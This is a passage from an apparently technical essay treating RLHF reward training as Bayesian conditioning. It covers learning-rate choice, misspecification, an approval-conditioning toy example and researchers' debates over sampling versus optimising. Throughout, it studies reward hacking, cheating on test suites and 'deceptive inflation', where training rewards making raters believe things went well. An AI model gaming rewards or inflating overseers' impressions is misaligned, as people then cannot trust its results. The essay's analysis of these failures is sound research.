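The strength of the update is also harder to justify. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) explains that in statistics the learning rate (the counterpart of 1/β) mainly controls how spread out the posterior is, so statisticians can calibrate it, for example by requiring that 95% regions contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Even then, different methods give different results. In one example in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a method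 that refits the posterior to resampled data met the 95% target at every sample size, while SafeBayes tended to choose too large a learning rate and its regions missed the true value too often. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds that very few methods exist for choosing a learning rate before collecting any data.

The problem is worse for reward training because there is no true value for a region to contain. Developers can still pick the β that gives the best answers according to trusted labels, but this shows only that the setting is useful, not that giving the evidence that much weight was justified.

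The word "misspecified" needs similar care. It applies literally to the reward model, because we can compare the probabilities it assigns to raters' choices with the choices they actually make, but not to the step that reweights the base model. In generalised Bayes, the target is whatever minimises the expected loss, so a loss can't be wrong about its own target, although it can be the wrong loss to use. Calling a reward a wrong likelihood is therefore shorthand for saying that it departs from the true value. That claim is clear enough when the hack scores 3 and is worth −1, but the standard comes from what the designers want, not from Bayes' rule.

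### An event that someone could observe

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by conditioning on an event that could happen. In Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transform, the event is that a rater prefers the answer to a reference answer. If raters judge answers one at a time, the event can simply be that a rater marks the answer as good, with no reference answer required. A reward model trained on such marks learns the log-odds of a good mark, and the log-sigmoid converts these into the log probability required for the update.

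We can then test calibration by collecting answers that the reward model gives an 80% chance of approval and checking whether raters approve of 80% of them. We can also test the trained model. At β = 1, it should write the same mix of answers we would get by sampling from the base model, showing each answer to a rater and keeping the approved ones.

Other values of β need a more complicated event. Wang and colleagues add the exponent 1/β by hand to control the strength of the update. At β = 0.5, the event is that two independent raters both approve, and at β = 0.001, it is that a thousand all approve. At β = 10, the likelihood is the tenth root of one rater's probability of approval, and no natural event has that probability.

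Even a perfectly calibrated model of approval can lead to hacking. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference is again as good as the good answer, and the reward model is exactly right about the raters, who prefer the hack to the reference 88% of the time. Conditioning on one rater's approval raises the share of hacks from 1% to 2.3%, and conditioning on the approval of ten independent raters raises it to 85%. This inference is correct, since 85% of the base model's answers that all ten raters would approve really are hacks. The likelihood, the prior and the calculation are all accurate, so the fault lies in choosing approval as the event to condition on.

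In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes this kind of failure when people see only part of what an AI system does. Training then rewards whatever makes them believe that things went well. One of two conditions for what Emmons calls deceptive inflation is that people overestimate the results more than they would under the best policy by their actual preferences. In the three-answer example, the best policy always gives the good answer, which the proxy doesn't overestimate, so its average overestimate is zero. The base model's is 0.04, and training at β = 0.5 raises it to 1.96.

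### One posterior, several diagnoses

The posterior depends only on the product π0(x) exp(r(x)/β), so we can't tell from the posterior alone whether to blame a hack on the reward or on the base model. If we multiply the base model's probability of each answer x by any positive factor f(x), rescale, and subtract β log f(x) from the answer's reward, the posterior doesn't change.

Each row of the table combines a different base model with a different reward. All three give the same posterior at β = 0.5, with 45% good answers, 6% mediocre ones and 49% hacks.

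| Base model (good, mediocre, hack) | Reward (same order) | Hacks at β = 1 | Hacks at β = 0.5 | Hacks at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, 1% | 1, 0, 3 | 10% | 49% | 98% |
| 32.6%, 31.9%, 35.5% | 1, 0, 1 | 45% | 49% | 52% |
| 1.6%, 1.6%, 96.8% | 1, 0, −1 | 86% | 49% | 2% |

The top row has an ordinary base model and a reward that badly overrates the hack. The bottom row has a perfect reward and a base model that almost always hacks. Someone who saw only the model trained at β = 0.5 could not tell whether the reward or the base model caused the hacking. Training at other values of β would show which, because lowering β makes hacks more common in the top row and rarer in the bottom row. In practice, then, the likelihood is whatever sets the slope of the log-odds line, and the prior is whatever sets its intercept.

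Varying β can't separate a wrong reward from an overconfident one, since only someone who can judge the answers knows what the slope should be. It also can't show where the prior came from. If the base model has already had a round of reward training, the prior is an approximate posterior, and a hack that the old reward encouraged now looks like a fault in the base model. Developers can check for this by training an earlier version of the model on the same reward at the same β. If training reaches the posterior both times, the log-odds of a hack will differ between the two trained models by the same amount as between the two base models. The reward cancels, so this comparison measures only the prior's contribution.

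Some disputes over blame can't be settled even with all the measurements. Suppose a test suite passes both an honest program and a cheat. One person blames the tests for rewarding cheats, and another blames the base model for writing them. At a fixed β, making the cheat rarer in the base model has the same effect as lowering its reward. We can judge the reward against the true value, but we have no comparable standard for the base model, which may be excellent at predicting people who sometimes cheat. Calling the base model a bad prior often means only that it is easier to change than the reward.

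### The same optimum, different advice

The goal reading and the likelihood reading share an optimum, so no prediction about trained models derived from the algebra alone can favour one over the other. The o3 experiment tested a prediction of a constant gap, which also required assuming that teaching a model a belief has the same effect before and after reward training. The result could count against that assumption, or against the idea that o3 had reached the posterior, but not against an algebraic identity.

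Korbak and colleagues can reply that the likelihood reading suggests different training methods, some of which are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. For example, Fan describes reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which developers sample answers from the base model, weight each one by exp(r/β), and train the model to predict them. This method aims at the same posterior as reinforcement learning but minimises the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse. Fan found that it performed about as well as standard methods on Qwen3 models, but it is fragile. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, a typical sample of a hundred answers contains one hack, which gets 49% of the training weight.

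Starting from a target distribution can also lead to rewards that no one would choose as a goal. Suppose a model writes biographies, one in ten of them about women, and its developers want half. Maximising a score for each biography can't express this target, because if biographies of women score higher, the model should write nothing else. With a KL penalty of weight β, the odds have to rise ninefold and log 9 is about 2.2, so a biography of a woman should get 2.2β more reward than any other. No one would arrive at that number by asking how much better a biography is when its subject is a woman. The number is a setting chosen to produce a given mixture, not evidence about the biographies, so the example supports choosing a target distribution rather than treating rewards as evidence.

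Developers have often used β to limit how far a model moves from its base model. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* recounts that the first paper to use RLHF on language models set a target KL divergence from the base model and adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% at a time, to keep the model near it. An advantage of this method is that doubling every reward changes nothing in the end, because β doubles too. But if the rewards were pure noise, β would keep falling until the model reached the target, whereas someone weighing evidence would not change their beliefs at all.

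The same lecture shows a run that trained OLMo-2-7B directly on problems with automatic checks, with β set to zero. The reward rose over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture presents this as healthy. If a check is perfectly reliable, a Bayesian has little reason not to treat its result as conclusive.

The likelihood reading is therefore better as advice on how to set up training than as a description of what developers have been doing. Good advice can also come from treating reward as a goal, since Jessica Taylor designed quantilisers for agents that pursue a flawed goal.

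### Choosing the best answer or sampling a good one

Even if nothing were wrong with the posterior, it isn't obvious that a model should sample from it. A doctor who thinks there is a 70% chance of one illness and a 30% chance of another will normally treat the first, if the treatments are otherwise alike. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities would lead to the right treatment only 58% of the time, rather than 70%. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent updates its beliefs and then takes the best action, but the optimal policy under penalised reward training samples its action from the posterior.

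Paul Christiano raised this issue in the comments on Korbak's post setting out the Bayesian view. Christiano liked the separation of modelling from inference, but thought that a model should often give the single output that looks best given its beliefs. He argued that if people want ten varied answers, the reward should include variety. If a model gets several attempts at a problem, he thought it should look for the best attempt given that the earlier ones failed, which also produces variety. He regarded staying close to the original distribution as something of a hack, useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and slowing its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

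Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed and thought it very important that RLHF produce a real conditional of the original model. One reason was that people may never be able to give good feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, and staying close to existing data then protects against optimising bad feedback. The other was that we might want a model that predicts the world well. Such a model's usefulness comes from the original distribution, and feedback only selects which part to use.

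Korbak added that web text may already reflect human knowledge and values fairly well. The reward model's task is then easier, because it has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text. Another commenter replied that none of this explained why anyone would want variety from an agent that acts in the world. Korbak accepted that staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end for someone who wants a decision-maker.

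Much of the disagreement depends on how good the feedback is. In the three-answer example, always choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward gives a true value of −1, while sampling from the posterior at β = 1 gives 0.57. If the reward were equal to the true value, always choosing the best answer would give 1, and sampling would give 0.73. Christiano's advice is therefore sound for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but dangerous for an essay whose errors raters can't spot.

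Hubinger's second reason requires more than a KL penalty can provide. With the penalty, training conditions the base model on the optimality event, but that event may only be passing an artificial filter. For a predictor of the world, the condition should be something that could happen in the world, such as a reader's approval. Even a real conditional can be unsafe: when the base model is conditioned on approval from ten independent raters, 85% of its answers are hacks.

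Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the overoptimisation experiments, thought the choice mattered less in practice at the time. When training changes a model only slightly, almost any method that raises the reward and limits the change can work. Hilton expected the trade-off between exploring and exploiting to matter more if training went much further.

### A posterior over weights

A Bayesian account of a neural network usually concerns its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than its answers. In supervised learning, every setting of the weights gives the training data some probability, which serves as the likelihood. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning doesn't supply such a likelihood.

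In reinforcement learning, the data are runs that the agent produced. We can measure each run's regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best policy would have. The average regret measures how good the agent's current weights are, but not how good other weights would be, because an agent with other weights would have produced different runs. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every possible setting of the weights, and the data provide one only for the weights that generated them.

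(The posterior over answers doesn't have this problem, because a fixed reward model can score any answer, whoever wrote it.)

Elliott and colleagues get around this by multiplying each run's regret by the run's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in nine runs out of ten, with a regret of 0.4, and cheats in the tenth, with a recorded regret of 0. We want to evaluate new weights that would make the agent cheat half the time. The regret of each honest run is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and that of the cheating run by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The average is then 9 × 0.56 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.2, which is correct for an agent that cheats half the time. If the original agent never cheated, reweighting its runs could not recover the regret of cheating.

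With n runs, the posterior is then

posterior of w ∝ (prior of w) × exp(−n × estimated regret of w).

This is again a Gibbs posterior. As in control as inference, the exponential comes from the principle that probability falls exponentially with loss, so the reward doesn't become ordinary evidence when the distribution is over weights instead of answers.

The prior plays a different part here, however. In the posterior over answers, the base model has the same influence for as long as β stays fixed. In the posterior over weights, the prior matters less and less as runs accumulate, and the complexity of each policy matters instead. For large n, the posterior favours regions of weights where

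n × regret + λ log n

is small. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity, and it is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. Suppose a simple policy has 0.1 more regret than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. The posterior then favours the simple policy up to about 650 runs and the complex one after that.

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches by training a small network to guide a mouse to cheese on a grid. In one example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. In the last phase, the estimate drifted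 down in every run even though the behaviour hardly changed.

A mouse that heads for the corner because the cheese is often there has learned a shortcut. The posterior over answers has no term for complexity, so it can't explain why a shortcut might be learned before the right behaviour. The posterior over weights can, but the mouse's network was trained from scratch, without a base model or a KL penalty. The exact relationship between the posterior over weights and training by gradient descent is still an open problem.
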